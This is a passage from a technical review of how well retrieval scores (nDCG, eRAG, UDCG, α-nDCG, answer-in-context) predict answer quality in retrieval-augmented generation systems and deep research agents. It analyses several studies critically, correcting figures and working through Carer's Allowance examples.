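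The correlation fell as the prompt got longer. Tian and colleagues suspect that the non-relevant passages in longer lists caused this. It may also be that a long list usually contains what the model needs regardless of its nDCG, in which case differences in nDCG would matter less.

The averages are more encouraging, with MonoT5, the better ranker, beating BM25 in ten of the twelve comparisons. This is compatible with a small correlation across questions, because noise cancels in an average. Suppose relevance and utility correlate at 0.2, and one retriever's nDCG is a standard deviation higher than another's. If the same slope holds between retrievers, utility should be 0.2 standard deviations higher. With $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is about $0.98\sqrt{2/n}$ (treating the two sets of answers as independent), which is 0.21 for 43 questions and 0.017 for 6,980. The gain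 would therefore be hard to detect with 43 questions but easy to detect with 6,980.

Under the broader definition of relevance, MonoT5's results did not differ significantly from those with relevant passages only, and Tian and colleagues infer that further gains in relevance will probably bring little. Having only 43 and 54 questions weakens this conclusion too, because a useful difference could easily go undetected. Under a stricter definition of relevance, some of the differences were significant.

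A bigger problem is how Tian and colleagues scored the answers. They had no reference answers, so they used BERTScore to compare each answer with every passage judged relevant and kept the highest similarity. Those passages include any relevant ones in the prompt, so a model that paraphrases them scores well, while one that answers only "£204" may score poorly. If assessors had judged the old benefit guide relevant, an answer that repeated its £151 limit would score highly. Some of the gain in the table probably reflects closer similarity to the passages rather than better answers, and noise in the score may explain some of the missing correlation. Tian and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and plan to use human-written reference answers for the TREC questions.

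### When pruning beats relevance

*Less is More for RAG* (2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the finding about averages. It compares seven ways of ordering or filtering BM25's top five passages for each of 2,724 questions from Natural Questions before Qwen 2.5 7B answers. F1 scores each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the reference answer. Two of the methods prune passages that don't sufficiently reduce the model's uncertainty about the words it will write.

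| Method | nDCG, 1 passage | F1, 1 passage | nDCG, up to 5 | F1, up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25's own order | 0.052 | 0.176 | 0.082 | 0.230 |
| Yes/no relevance prompt | 0.054 | 0.191 | 0.083 | 0.231 |
| Likelihood of the question given the passage | 0.059 | 0.190 | 0.085 | 0.233 |
| BGE re-ranker | 0.090 | 0.217 | 0.100 | 0.231 |
| Cross-encoder re-ranker | 0.092 | 0.221 | 0.101 | 0.230 |
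| Pruning, lenient | 0.072 | 0.240 | 0.084 | 0.254 |
| Pruning, strict | 0.042 | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.268 |

Across all seven methods, the Spearman correlation between nDCG and F1 is 0.11 with one passage and −0.54 with up to five. *Less is More for RAG* concludes that relevance is an unreliable proxy for usefulness.

This result comes mostly from the two pruning methods. Without them, the correlation is 0.90 when the model is given one passage, so nDCG tracked F1 closely when the methods differed only in which passage they picked. With five passages, the five methods that don't prune gave the model the same passages in different orders. Their nDCG varies, but their F1 scores lie within 0.004 of one another, so the correlation of −0.30 is probably noise.

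Strict pruning often seems to have left the prompt with no passage. When there was room for one passage, pruning cut the average prompt on Natural Questions from 216 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 104. An empty list gets an nDCG of zero, so nDCG can't reward a retriever for withholding a useless passage. But the model can still answer from memory without a passage, and it apparently did so despite an instruction to use only the documents.

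### Labelling passages by the answers they produce

If relevance labels miss what helps a generator, a builder could let the generator label the passages itself. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced a method called eRAG that does this. The system answers the question $q$ once for each retrieved passage $d$, with only that passage in the prompt. Comparing the answer with the reference answer $y$ gives the passage its label:

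$$G_q(d)=E\big(M(q,\{d\}),\,y\big),$$

where $M$ is the generator and $E$ is the score that the builder uses for finished answers, such as exact match. The labels then go into an ordinary retrieval formula such as precision or nDCG. For the carer's question, the current list of conditions should produce "yes" and get a 1, while the old guide should produce "no" and get a 0. But the State Pension rule would also get a 1 if the model happened to guess "yes".

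Many short prompts take less computation than one long prompt because computation in a standard language model grows with the square of the input's length. Salemi and Zamani measured an average speed-up of about 2.5 times. On Natural Questions, memory use fell from 75 to 1.5 gigabytes when they processed one passage at a time.

They tested eRAG on five datasets from KILT, a collection of tasks based on Wikipedia. The generator was T5-small, which has only 60 million parameters, trained to read 50 passages at once. The table gives Kendall's correlation across questions between the retrieval score and the answer score, using BM25 and whichever retrieval formula did best for each kind of label:

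| Source of the passage labels | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | FEVER (fact-checking) | Wizard of Wikipedia (dialogue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage contains the answer | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.40 | n/a | n/a |
| Passage is from an article marked relevant | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B judges relevance | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| eRAG | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

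Salemi and Zamani report improvements in correlation of 0.168 to 0.494 over the best alternative. The lower figure is for Natural Questions. On FEVER, the table implies a gap of 0.54, which is above the reported range. They conclude that the best way to evaluate the passages is to use the model that reads them.

Some of eRAG's lead comes from being compared with weak baselines. KILT marks whole articles as relevant, so every 100-word passage from a marked article counts as relevant, even if it has nothing to do with the question. In the KILT results, the simple check for the answer text did much better than these article labels. Brabant found a similar contrast at Orange, where recall of the right document barely correlated with answer grades and recall of the right words correlated more strongly.

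Question difficulty probably also raises eRAG's correlation with answer quality. If T5-small can answer a question from memory or by guessing, it will tend to be right both with each passage alone and with all 50. The question then gets a high eRAG score and a good answer, even if retrieval contributed nothing. The task in FEVER is to judge whether a claim is true, so guesses often succeed, and eRAG's lead is largest there. Brabant warned about this problem in studies that test only one system.

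T5-small's design may also have favoured eRAG slightly. It used Fusion-in-Decoder, which processes each passage separately before combining them, much as eRAG does. In a test with ten passages, the correlation was a little lower when the model read them as one continuous text, but the difference was not significant. As in the study by Tian and colleagues, the correlation fell as the number of passages grew.

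### Counting harm as well as help

An eRAG label is 0 for a passage that makes the model decline and also for one that makes it answer wrongly. Trappolini and colleagues wanted a score that separates these cases. Their score, UDCG (Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain), builds on the distracting effect that Amiraz and colleagues defined. Each passage gets a utility $u_i$ equal to the chance that the model answers when it sees only that passage, with a plus sign if the passage is relevant and a minus sign if it isn't. The score for a whole list is

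$$\text{UDCG}=\sigma\big(\bar u_{+}+\gamma\,\bar u_{-}\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\bar u_{+}$ and $\bar u_{-}$ are the sums of the positive and negative utilities, each divided by the number of passages in the list. The weight $\gamma$ is 1/3, so a distracting passage counts for a third as much as an equally strong relevant one.

Suppose the carer's question retrieves the current conditions (utility 0.9), the old guide (−0.8), the State Pension rule (−0.3) and two harmless passages (−0.1 each). The positive part is 0.9/5 = 0.18. The negative part is −1.3/5 = −0.26, which becomes −0.087 after multiplying by the weight. The sum is 0.093, which gives a UDCG of 0.523. Replacing the old guide with another harmless passage raises UDCG to 0.535 but doesn't change nDCG.

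The formula can also rank a worse list above a better one. One relevant passage at 0.9 with four distractors at −0.9 gives a sum of 0.18 − 0.24 = −0.06 and a UDCG of 0.485. Five harmless irrelevant passages at −0.1 each give a sum of −0.033 and a higher UDCG of 0.492. Yet models answered 76% to 84% of questions correctly with one relevant passage and four strong distractors, while the best they can do with the harmless list is decline to answer. This error may not matter often, since lists with four strong distractors are rare in practice, but it shows that adding up separate effects is a rough approximation.

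To test UDCG, Trappolini and colleagues built ten contexts for each question, each with five passages drawn at random from the top 25. Half of the contexts contained a relevant passage. Six open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered questions from five datasets. The researchers ranked each question's contexts by the answers they led to, putting correct answers first, then refusals, then wrong answers. They compared this ranking with the ranking from each retrieval score.

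| Score | Lowest Spearman correlation | Highest | Average of 30 model–dataset pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDCG | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Precision | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Whether any passage is relevant | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| nDCG | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| eRAG | −0.13 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

The paper says UDCG improves on nDCG by an average of 36%, or ten points. The ten-point figure is correct, but an increase from 0.54 to 0.64 is 18%.

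On Natural Questions, the improvement comes in three steps of about the same size. Averaged over the six models, the correlation for nDCG is 0.52. Ignoring order, which turns nDCG into precision, raises it to 0.55. Replacing yes-or-no relevance with the model's chance of answering raises it to 0.58, and subtracting for distracting passages raises it to 0.61. A version of UDCG with learned weights for each position did almost no better, which fits the earlier finding that order matters little in short lists.

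Such high correlations partly reflect the study design. An answer counts as correct only if the context contains a relevant passage, so answers from the half of contexts without one are always marked wrong. A yes-or-no check for a relevant passage identifies these contexts perfectly, and it correlates slightly better with correctness than nDCG does. A real retriever's lists for one question would usually differ less, so correlations should be lower.

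UDCG also requires more computation than nDCG. It needs relevance labels and the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the labels with access to the reference answer, except for one dataset that came with its own.

When Trappolini and colleagues chose the best five of 25 passages by relevance labels and by these utilities, they also tried eRAG's labels. The cells give the share of correct answers, then the share of wrong ones:

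| Model | Relevance labels | eRAG labels | UDCG's utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.6% / 15.0% | 60.5% / 16.5% | 72.9% / 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.5% / 10.6% | 64.4% / 12.0% | 75.1% / 4.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.4% / 9.5% | 65.9% / 10.3% | 80.2% / 3.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 74.2% / 18.2% | 66.6% / 21.7% | 76.0% / 10.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 76.2% / 13.3% | 62.7% / 16.4% | 76.9% / 6.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.1% / 9.4% | 62.1% / 11.5% | 73.5% / 4.8% |

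Only 71% to 77% of the contexts selected by eRAG's labels contained a relevant passage, compared with 87% for the other two methods. With every model, these contexts led to fewer correct answers than those selected by plain relevance labels.

### Why eRAG succeeds in one study and fails in the other

Both studies used Natural Questions and TriviaQA, so the datasets can't explain the whole disagreement. In Salemi and Zamani's study, eRAG's best Spearman correlations on these datasets were close to 0.6. Trappolini and colleagues found 0.31 to 0.41 on Natural Questions and 0.14 to 0.32 on TriviaQA.

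Salemi and Zamani compared different questions within one system, where an easy question can raise both the eRAG score and the answer score. Trappolini and colleagues compared different contexts for the same question, which removes this effect. Each of their contexts also consisted of five randomly drawn passages, where a single relevant passage often decides the result. In Salemi and Zamani's main test, by contrast, T5-small read a retriever's top 50 passages.

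The rules for a correct answer also differ. Trappolini and colleagues told the models to decline if the passages lacked the answer, and gave no credit for a correct answer without a relevant passage. Under eRAG, an irrelevant passage gets a good label if the model answers correctly from memory, so a passage can get a good label from eRAG but add nothing to the final result.

The third difference may be the most damaging. eRAG is supposed to label passages with the same measure that grades the finished answers, as Salemi and Zamani did. Trappolini and colleagues labelled passages with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, but had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the finished answers. If the reference is "£204 a week", the wrong answer "£151 a week" shares two of three words and gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.67. The correct answer "Yes, the limit is £204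 a week" gets 0.60, because four of its seven words are not in the reference. A refusal gets 0. eRAG can therefore rank a passage that misleads the model above one that leads it to decline, which could explain why some of its correlations are negative.

Trappolini and colleagues mention ROUGE-L as one reason for eRAG's poor results. They didn't rerun eRAG with Gemini's grades as labels, so their study shows only that this version of eRAG works badly. A fair comparison would use the same contexts and the same grader for both methods. It would also average the scores over questions and check whether they rank retrievers correctly, since both studies measured correlation only at the query level.

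### Whether the answer reaches the prompt

Using any of these scores assumes that the model receives the text the retriever found. *Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) studied systems with so little room in the prompt that they have to cut most of the retrieved text. Its diagnostic, answer-in-context, is 1 if the reference answer appears word for word in the final prompt and 0 otherwise.

In the main test, a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters answered 500 HotpotQA questions from snippets totalling at most 160 tokens. Bala compared several ways of choosing the snippets and repeated the test with three random seeds. Recall@5 alone explained 8.5% of the variance in F1, and adding answer-in-context raised this to 25.7%. On MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two other sets of questions that require several facts, adding answer-in-context raised the explained variance by 23 and 27 percentage points.

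Recall contributed little once answer-in-context was in the model. In a regression with two predictors, the share of variance that only one of them explains is

$$\beta^2(1-r_{12}^2),$$

where $\beta$ is its standardised coefficient and $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the predictors. On HotpotQA, the coefficients were 0.46 for answer-in-context and 0.10 for recall, and the two correlated at 0.41. Answer-in-context therefore explains about 17.6% on its own, and recall explains about 0.8%.

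The answer text was missing from the prompt in 27% of the cases where retrieval placed all the necessary documents in the top five. Average F1 was 0.20 in those cases and 0.61 in the rest. Bala notes that a minority of the prompts without the answer text had the answer in different words, so cutting the text removed the answer in fewer than 27% of cases.

Models do better, as expected, when the prompt contains the answer, but the answers to harder questions may also be dropped from the prompt more often. Bala therefore looked at changes to the prompt. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, one method of choosing snippets included 5.4 percentage points more of the necessary documents than another, but it didn't preserve the answer more often, and F1 did not improve. On HotpotQA, a tool that shortens text by deleting words preserved the answer 24 percentage points less often than Bala's best method, and F1 was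 0.125 lower. The second comparison is harder to interpret because deleting words also makes the remaining text harder to read.

The size of these effects depends on the token limit. A limit of 160 tokens barely fits one 100-word passage, and current systems usually send the generator far more text. The problem could still arise in a system that filters or summarises passages before the generator reads them.

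The word-for-word check can also miss useful pages. The answer to the carer's question is "yes", but the benefit page may not contain that word. For long answers, Bala offers a version that measures partial overlap. On one set of expert questions where the exact check never found a match, this version's correlation with F1 was 0.32. When an answer must cover many separate facts, nugget-based retrieval scores like those Samuel and colleagues tested are more suitable.

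### Predicting quality one question at a time

A live system has no reference answer or human relevance labels for a new question, so it can't compute UDCG, eRAG or answer-in-context. It has to estimate its answer's quality from the information available to it. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) tested such estimates on 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, using Llama-3-8B and three retrievers.

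Some of their signals estimate relevance, for example from the top passage's retrieval score or from how tightly the passages cluster in vector space. Others measure how predictable the model finds the passages, how readable they are, and how confident the model was in each word of its answer. A linear regression, trained on other questions, combines them. Utility here is the plain difference in F1 with and without passages, and answer quality is F1 with them. The table gives Spearman correlations with two passages in the prompt, as ranges over the three retrievers:

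| Signals | Utility of the passages | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best single relevance estimate | 0.19–0.20 | 0.22–0.30 |
| Five relevance estimates combined | 0.20–0.22 | 0.25–0.30 |
| All signals available before the answer | 0.21–0.24 | 0.29–0.33 |
| Confidence in the answer alone | 0.14–0.15 | 0.26–0.30 |
| All signals, before and after | 0.25–0.26 | 0.37–0.40 |

Combining the model's confidence with relevance estimates predicts answer quality better than using either alone. As the number of passages in the prompt increased from two to ten, confidence became a more accurate predictor, while the signals available before generation became less accurate. By ten passages, those signals added little to confidence.

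A correlation of 0.40 is too low to protect most users. Suppose half of a system's answers are bad, and the system attaches a warning to the 20% of answers with the lowest predicted quality. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 73% of the flagged answers would be bad, compared with 50% if the system flagged answers at random. But about 71% of the bad answers would carry no warning.

The same study gives more support for choosing retrievers by their average quality. Mean F1 with two passages was 0.33 with BM25, 0.40 after MonoT5 re-ranked the results, and 0.48 with e5. Within each retriever, the relevance estimates were still weak predictors of answer quality for individual questions.

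A predictor trained on the task can reach much higher correlations. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) predicted whether retrieval would improve an answer. They measured improvement as the logarithm of the ratio between answer quality with and without passages. They used two models with 8 and 10 billion parameters, two retrievers and three datasets, with 3,600 test questions each, and compared the answers with the references using three automatic measures.

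| Information the predictor uses | Pearson correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Statistics on the question's words | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| The size and spread of retrieval scores | −0.06 to 0.21 |
| Question and passages, with training | 0.12 to 0.50 |
| The generator's internal state before it writes, with training | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Question, passages and both finished answers, with training | 0.45 to 0.89 |

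The predictor in the fourth row processes the question once with passages and once without, and estimates the quality of each answer from the model's internal activity. It needs access to the model's weights, but the model doesn't have to write two full answers. Predictions were much better when the model wrote the first few words of each answer, though going beyond about eight tokens added little.

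The correlation of 0.89 is less impressive than it looks. It's the result for one measure, the similarity between embeddings of the answer and the reference, and the predictor was trained on that same measure. Dado and colleagues then used the predictions to decide, question by question, whether to retrieve, and had GPT-4o grade the results for one of the generators with BM25:

| Policy | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
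|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.380 | 0.317 | 0.623 |
| Always retrieve | 0.477 | 0.525 | 0.764 |
| Predict from both finished answers | 0.492 | 0.513 | 0.773 |
| Predict from the internal state | 0.501 | 0.530 | 0.782 |
| Perfect choice for every question | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.821 |

On HotpotQA, the predictor that compares both finished answers did worse than always retrieving, although its correlation with the gain in embedding similarity was 0.73. It had apparently learned more about what makes an answer resemble the reference than about what makes it correct. The predictor that uses the internal state did best on all three datasets, closing 30%, 8% and 32% of the gap between always retrieving and a perfect choice. By the automatic measures, the benefit was generally smaller with e5, where there was less bad retrieval to avoid.

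Dado and colleagues trained on 24,000 questions with reference answers from each dataset, separately for each combination of generator and retriever. A government agency would need a comparable set of graded questions about benefits for its chatbot, and would probably have to train again whenever it changed the retriever or language model.

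## Correlation studies on reports and on systems that search repeatedly

A question about the earnings limit for Carer's Allowance has a one-line answer, but a full guide to the benefit must cover the limit, the expenses a carer can deduct, the rule for people with a State Pension and several other points. One passage is unlikely to contain them all, so retrieval scores for such requests count how many different points the retrieved passages cover.

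### Counting each point once

Subtopic recall is the share of a request's nuggets that appear anywhere in the first $k$ passages. With $N$ for all the nuggets and $N(d_i)$ for those in the passage at rank $i$,

$$\text{StRecall@}k=\frac{|N(d_1)\cup\dots\cup N(d_k)|}{|N|}.$$

Order and repetition make no difference to it. They do to α-nDCG, which keeps the rank discount of nDCG but gives a nugget less credit each time it recurs. The passage at rank $i$ earns

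$$g_i=\sum_{n\in N(d_i)}(1-\alpha)^{c_{n,i}},$$

where $c_{n,i}$ is the number of earlier passages that contain nugget $n$. With the usual α of 0.5, a second mention earns half and a third a quarter. The rest works as in nDCG.

Suppose the carer's guide should contain five nuggets: the limit (A), deductible expenses (B), the State Pension rule (C), the rule for shared care (D) and Carer's Credit (E).

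| Rank | Nuggets in the passage | Gain | Gain after rank discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | A again | 0.5 | 0.315 |
| 3 | B and C | 2 | 1.000 |
| 4 | B again | 0.5 | 0.215 |
| 5 | D | 1 | 0.387 |

The passages contain four of the five nuggets, so subtopic recall is 0.8. If the collection has one more useful passage, about Carer's Credit, the best order totals 3.755, so α-nDCG is 2.918 / 3.755 = 0.78. Replacing the repeat at rank 2 with that passage raises subtopic recall to 1 and α-nDCG to 0.86. An ordinary nDCG that credited every nugget in full, even when repeated, would be 0.87 in both cases.

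Graders can check the finished answer against the same nuggets. Upadhyay and colleagues describe how this worked at TREC 2025. Several language models extracted nuggets from relevant documents, and software merged them and marked each as "vital" or "okay". NIST's assessors then edited the lists for 22 requests. For each answer, a person or a model decided whether it supported each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The strict vital score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. This score depends on the grader. With the same edited nuggets, the assessors gave their top system 0.39, and GPT-4.1 gave it 0.48.

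### Fifteen retrieval set-ups and four pipelines

Samuel and colleagues tested whether coverage in the passages predicts coverage in the answer. One of their text collections, NeuCLIR24, has 19 report requests, each a paragraph long with a profile of the reader, and more than 10 million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. The other, RAG24, has 55 shorter questions, such as why trade-offs matter to a business. They ran 15 retrieval set-ups with pipelines that all used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and could read up to 50 documents:

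- GPT-Researcher with one query, which searches once for the original request
- GPT-Researcher with three queries, two of which the model writes
- Bullet List, which writes ten queries, takes five documents for each, and extracts and groups the facts
- LangGraph, which searches, looks for gaps and searches again (on NeuCLIR24 only, because of its cost)

An automatic grader, Auto-ARGUE, turned each nugget into a question with an answer. A report got credit for a nugget only if it also cited a document that contained the nugget.

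The first comparison pools every request with every retrieval set-up. It gives these correlations with the coverage of the answers:

| Pipeline | NeuCLIR24: α-nDCG | NeuCLIR24: subtopic recall | NeuCLIR24: relevance nDCG | RAG24: α-nDCG | RAG24: subtopic recall | RAG24: relevance nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, 1 query | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| GPT-Researcher, 3 queries | 0.35 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
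| Bullet List | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| LangGraph | 0.33 | 0.22 | −0.02 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

The NeuCLIR24 figures are based on 285 pairs of scores and the RAG24 figures on 825. (The paper gives 880, but 55 × 15 is 825.) For long report requests, the relevance of the documents is almost unrelated to the coverage of the report. For RAG24's simpler questions, relevance predicts coverage nearly as well as α-nDCG does, probably because one good document can often answer them.

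The highest of these correlations, 0.56, accounts for only 31% of the variance, and 0.26 accounts for 7%. Pooling requests also lets differences in difficulty between them raise the correlation. If a request's nuggets appear in many documents, both its retrieval coverage and its answer coverage will be high with any retriever. Relevance nDCG doesn't use the nuggets, so its correlation isn't raised in this way, and some of the coverage scores' advantage may come from using the same nuggets as the outcome measure. Computing correlations within each request, as Brabant recommends, would remove the effect of differences in difficulty.

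### From one query to many

The next table shows how the set-ups' average scores correlate with average answer coverage on NeuCLIR24. The intervals come from Fisher's transformation, as before.

| Pipeline | α-nDCG | 95% interval | Relevance nDCG, NeuCLIR24 | Relevance nDCG, RAG24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, 1 query | 0.81 | 0.51 to 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| GPT-Researcher, 3 queries | 0.49 | −0.03 to 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
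| Bullet List | 0.46 | −0.07 to 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| LangGraph | 0.29 | −0.26 to 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

When a system searches with one query, the choice of retrieval score hardly matters. Even relevance nDCG measured on a different benchmark, with different questions and documents, correlates at 0.90 (0.73 to 0.97). With LangGraph, the same score correlates at 0.09 (−0.44 to 0.58), probably because the retrieval scores measure the results for the original request, while LangGraph reads the results for queries that the model writes during the search.

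Samuel and colleagues write that coverage scores substantially outperform relevance scores on NeuCLIR24. In these averages, α-nDCG does so only for Bullet List. On RAG24, relevance nDCG matched or beat α-nDCG with all three pipelines (0.69 against 0.69, 0.51 against 0.40, and 0.91 against 0.87).

Bullet List writes ten queries and still has a correlation of 0.87 with α-nDCG on RAG24, so the number of queries isn't the whole explanation either. Samuel and colleagues suggest that ten queries about a short question mostly rephrase it, whereas ten queries about a complex request look for information on different points.

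A correlation across 15 set-ups can depend heavily on one result. On RAG24, GPT-Researcher with three queries covered between 51% and 62% of the nuggets with 14 of the set-ups, but only 26% with BM25 and one re-ranker. Leaving out that result raises the correlation with α-nDCG from 0.40 to 0.70.

### Choosing a retriever by its coverage score

Samuel and colleagues conclude that coverage scores are efficient proxies for the coverage of the answers. A direct test is the set-up with the best α-nDCG on NeuCLIR24 (0.72), a learned keyword method followed by a re-ranker from the Qwen3 family. Among the 15 set-ups, it ranked tenth in answer coverage with one query, eleventh with three queries, ninth with Bullet List and second with LangGraph.

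With one query, the chosen set-up covered 56.8% of the nuggets, a modest loss compared with 61.1% for the best. BM25 without re-ranking had the lowest α-nDCG and also the lowest coverage with one query (44.9%), so the score did identify the worst choice. As the earlier check without the three weakest set-ups suggested, the score is better at ruling out weak retrievers than at choosing among good ones.

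A builder could gain as much by changing the pipeline as by changing the retriever. Bullet List with plain BM25 covered 57.0%, about the same as the single-query pipeline with the top-scoring retriever. Repeated searching did not always help, though. LangGraph depended least on the retriever, but it averaged 54.1% across the 15 set-ups, below the single-query pipeline's 55.7%. LangGraph did best with re-ranked BM25.

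The coverage scores on RAG24 rely on labels made by a Llama model from the same family as the one that wrote the reports, because nobody had recorded which documents contain which nuggets. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and compare the labels with TREC's human relevance judgments, reporting a precision of 69% and a recall of 90%. They attribute the lower precision to the different definitions, because a document can be relevant without containing a given nugget. But this comparison doesn't show whether the model found the right nuggets in a document, which coverage scores depend on. Wrong nugget labels could be one reason coverage scores had no clear advantage on RAG24.

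A second grader, MiRAGE, gives credit for a nugget even without a suitable citation. Under MiRAGE, the correlations for α-nDCG on NeuCLIR24 fall to 0.68, 0.31 and 0.21 for the single-query, three-query and LangGraph pipelines, and stay at 0.46 for Bullet List. Some drop makes sense because Auto-ARGUE gives no credit for a point that the model recalls from training and can't cite, which ties its grades more closely to retrieval. For the single-query pipeline, relevance nDCG (0.69) now has a slightly higher correlation than all three coverage scores, although the paper says that coverage scores keep their advantage across pipelines.

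### Articles written from video

The task in the third collection, WikiVideo, is to write articles about 57 news events, based on 109,000 videos. Samuel and colleagues tested ten retrieval set-ups with one pipeline, built on a Qwen model that processes video. They used MiRAGE to grade the articles for coverage and for factual precision, the share of claims that are correct.

| Retrieval score | Correlation with coverage | Correlation with factual precision |
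|---|---|---|
| α-nDCG | −0.58 | 0.65 |
| Subtopic recall | −0.54 | 0.65 |
| Relevance nDCG | −0.68 | 0.65 |
| Recall on a larger video collection | −0.28 | 0.84 |

Better retrieval went with lower coverage. Samuel and colleagues explain that the model already had information about these events, which were major news between 2015 and 2023, so retrieval served to check facts rather than supply them. They base their conclusion that the findings hold for video on the correlation with factual precision. However, the rest of the study measures coverage, and the findings do not hold for coverage on this collection.

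The negative correlations come largely from the re-ranker. Adding it raised α-nDCG with all five video retrievers, but coverage fell with four of them, by 1.4 to 2.6 points. Perhaps a model given better videos keeps closer to what they show and leaves out information it learned in training. Coverage also varied little, from 86.6% to 90.9%, and with only ten set-ups, the confidence interval for the correlation of −0.58 runs from −0.89 to 0.08.

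The video results also cast doubt on the study's decision to leave out faithfulness. Factual precision isn't the same as faithfulness, but it ranged from 81.5% to 94.5% with the same generator, so retrieval can apparently affect more than the completeness of an answer, and coverage scores alone would not measure that effect.

### Different search engines under the same agent

LangGraph is a simple example of a deep research agent, a language model that directs its own searches. Web search results change from day to day, which makes it hard to tell whether an improvement comes from the agent or the search engine. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a fixed collection of about 100,000 web pages for 830 questions about obscure facts. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking which pages supply the evidence. Each question has an average of 6.1 such pages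 and 76 misleading ones.

Each agent could search with either BM25 or Qwen3-Embed-8B, an embedding model with 8 billion parameters. A search returned the beginnings of five pages.

| Agent | Accuracy, BM25 | Searches, BM25 | Accuracy, Qwen3-Embed-8B | Searches, Qwen3-Embed-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 23.2 | 70.1% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 25.9 | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 10.4 | 35.4% | 8.7 |
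| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 11.2 | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 7.4 | 28.7% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 0.9 | 10.4% | 0.9 |

Every agent did better with the embedding model, and nearly all of them searched slightly less. Chen and colleagues also scored the retrievers without an agent, using the full question as the query. BM25's nDCG@10 was 1.6 out of 100, and Qwen3-Embed-8B's was 20.3. Despite BM25's low score, GPT-5 answered more than half of the questions correctly with it, and beat GPT-4.1 with the better retriever by 20 points. A strong agent thus made up for much but not all of the weak retrieval.

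For agents that search only once or twice, ranking retrievers by the retrieval score nDCG@10 gave the same order as ranking them by the agents' accuracy. Chen and colleagues found this with five retrievers and two agents, Qwen3-32B and Search-R1 (a model trained to search). This fits the strong correlation that Samuel and colleagues found for a single query.

The agents' main difficulty was finding the evidence. When GPT-4.1 received all the evidence pages directly, its accuracy was 93.5%.

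The embedding model's lead over BM25 also depends on the collection. Chen and colleagues added about 9.7 million web pages, which made the collection nearly a hundred times larger (the paper says ten times). With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. On short-answer questions in *SAGE* (2026), another benchmark for research agents, BM25 was markedly better than the embedding-based retrievers in a test with Search-R1.

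### A weak retriever or a badly configured one

Much of BM25's poor showing seems to come from its settings. Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, tested five retrievers on the same benchmark, once with whole pages (of which the agent saw the first 512 tokens) and once with pages split into passages of up to 250 words. These are the results for the open-weight agent gpt-oss-20b, where recall is the share of evidence pages found over all of the agent's searches:

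| Retriever | Pages: recall | Pages: accuracy | Passages: recall | Passages: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, default settings | 36.6% | 25.9% | 61.6% | 57.2% |
| ColBERTv2 | 63.3% | 48.1% | 55.2% | 52.1% |
| SPLADE-v3 | 62.8% | 47.6% | 54.5% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-Embed-8B | 57.0% | 42.1% | 47.0% | 41.7% |
| RepLLaMA | 51.4% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 40.6% |

Better settings moved BM25 from last place to first among the retrievers tested on whole pages, raising its accuracy from 25.9% to 50.6%. Its default settings suit short texts and don't penalise length enough on long pages. Meng and colleagues chose the new settings using the benchmark's own questions, which gives BM25 some advantage, but they report that a wide range of settings works well.

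The agents' queries also suit keyword search. They look like web searches, full of names, numbers and quoted phrases, whereas developers train many neural retrievers on natural-language questions. Retrieval improved significantly when Meng and colleagues had a model rewrite the agent's queries as such questions. A retriever's score on a benchmark of natural-language questions may therefore poorly predict how well it works with an agent.

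Within each half of the table, the five retrievers rank in the same order by recall and by accuracy, but higher recall doesn't always go with higher accuracy when passages are compared with pages. ColBERTv2's recall was 8 points lower with passages than with pages, but its accuracy was 4 points higher. Recall counts a page as found even if the evidence lies beyond the part shown to the agent. The shorter passages also let the agent finish 98% of the questions before it ran out of space for more text, compared with 86% for pages.

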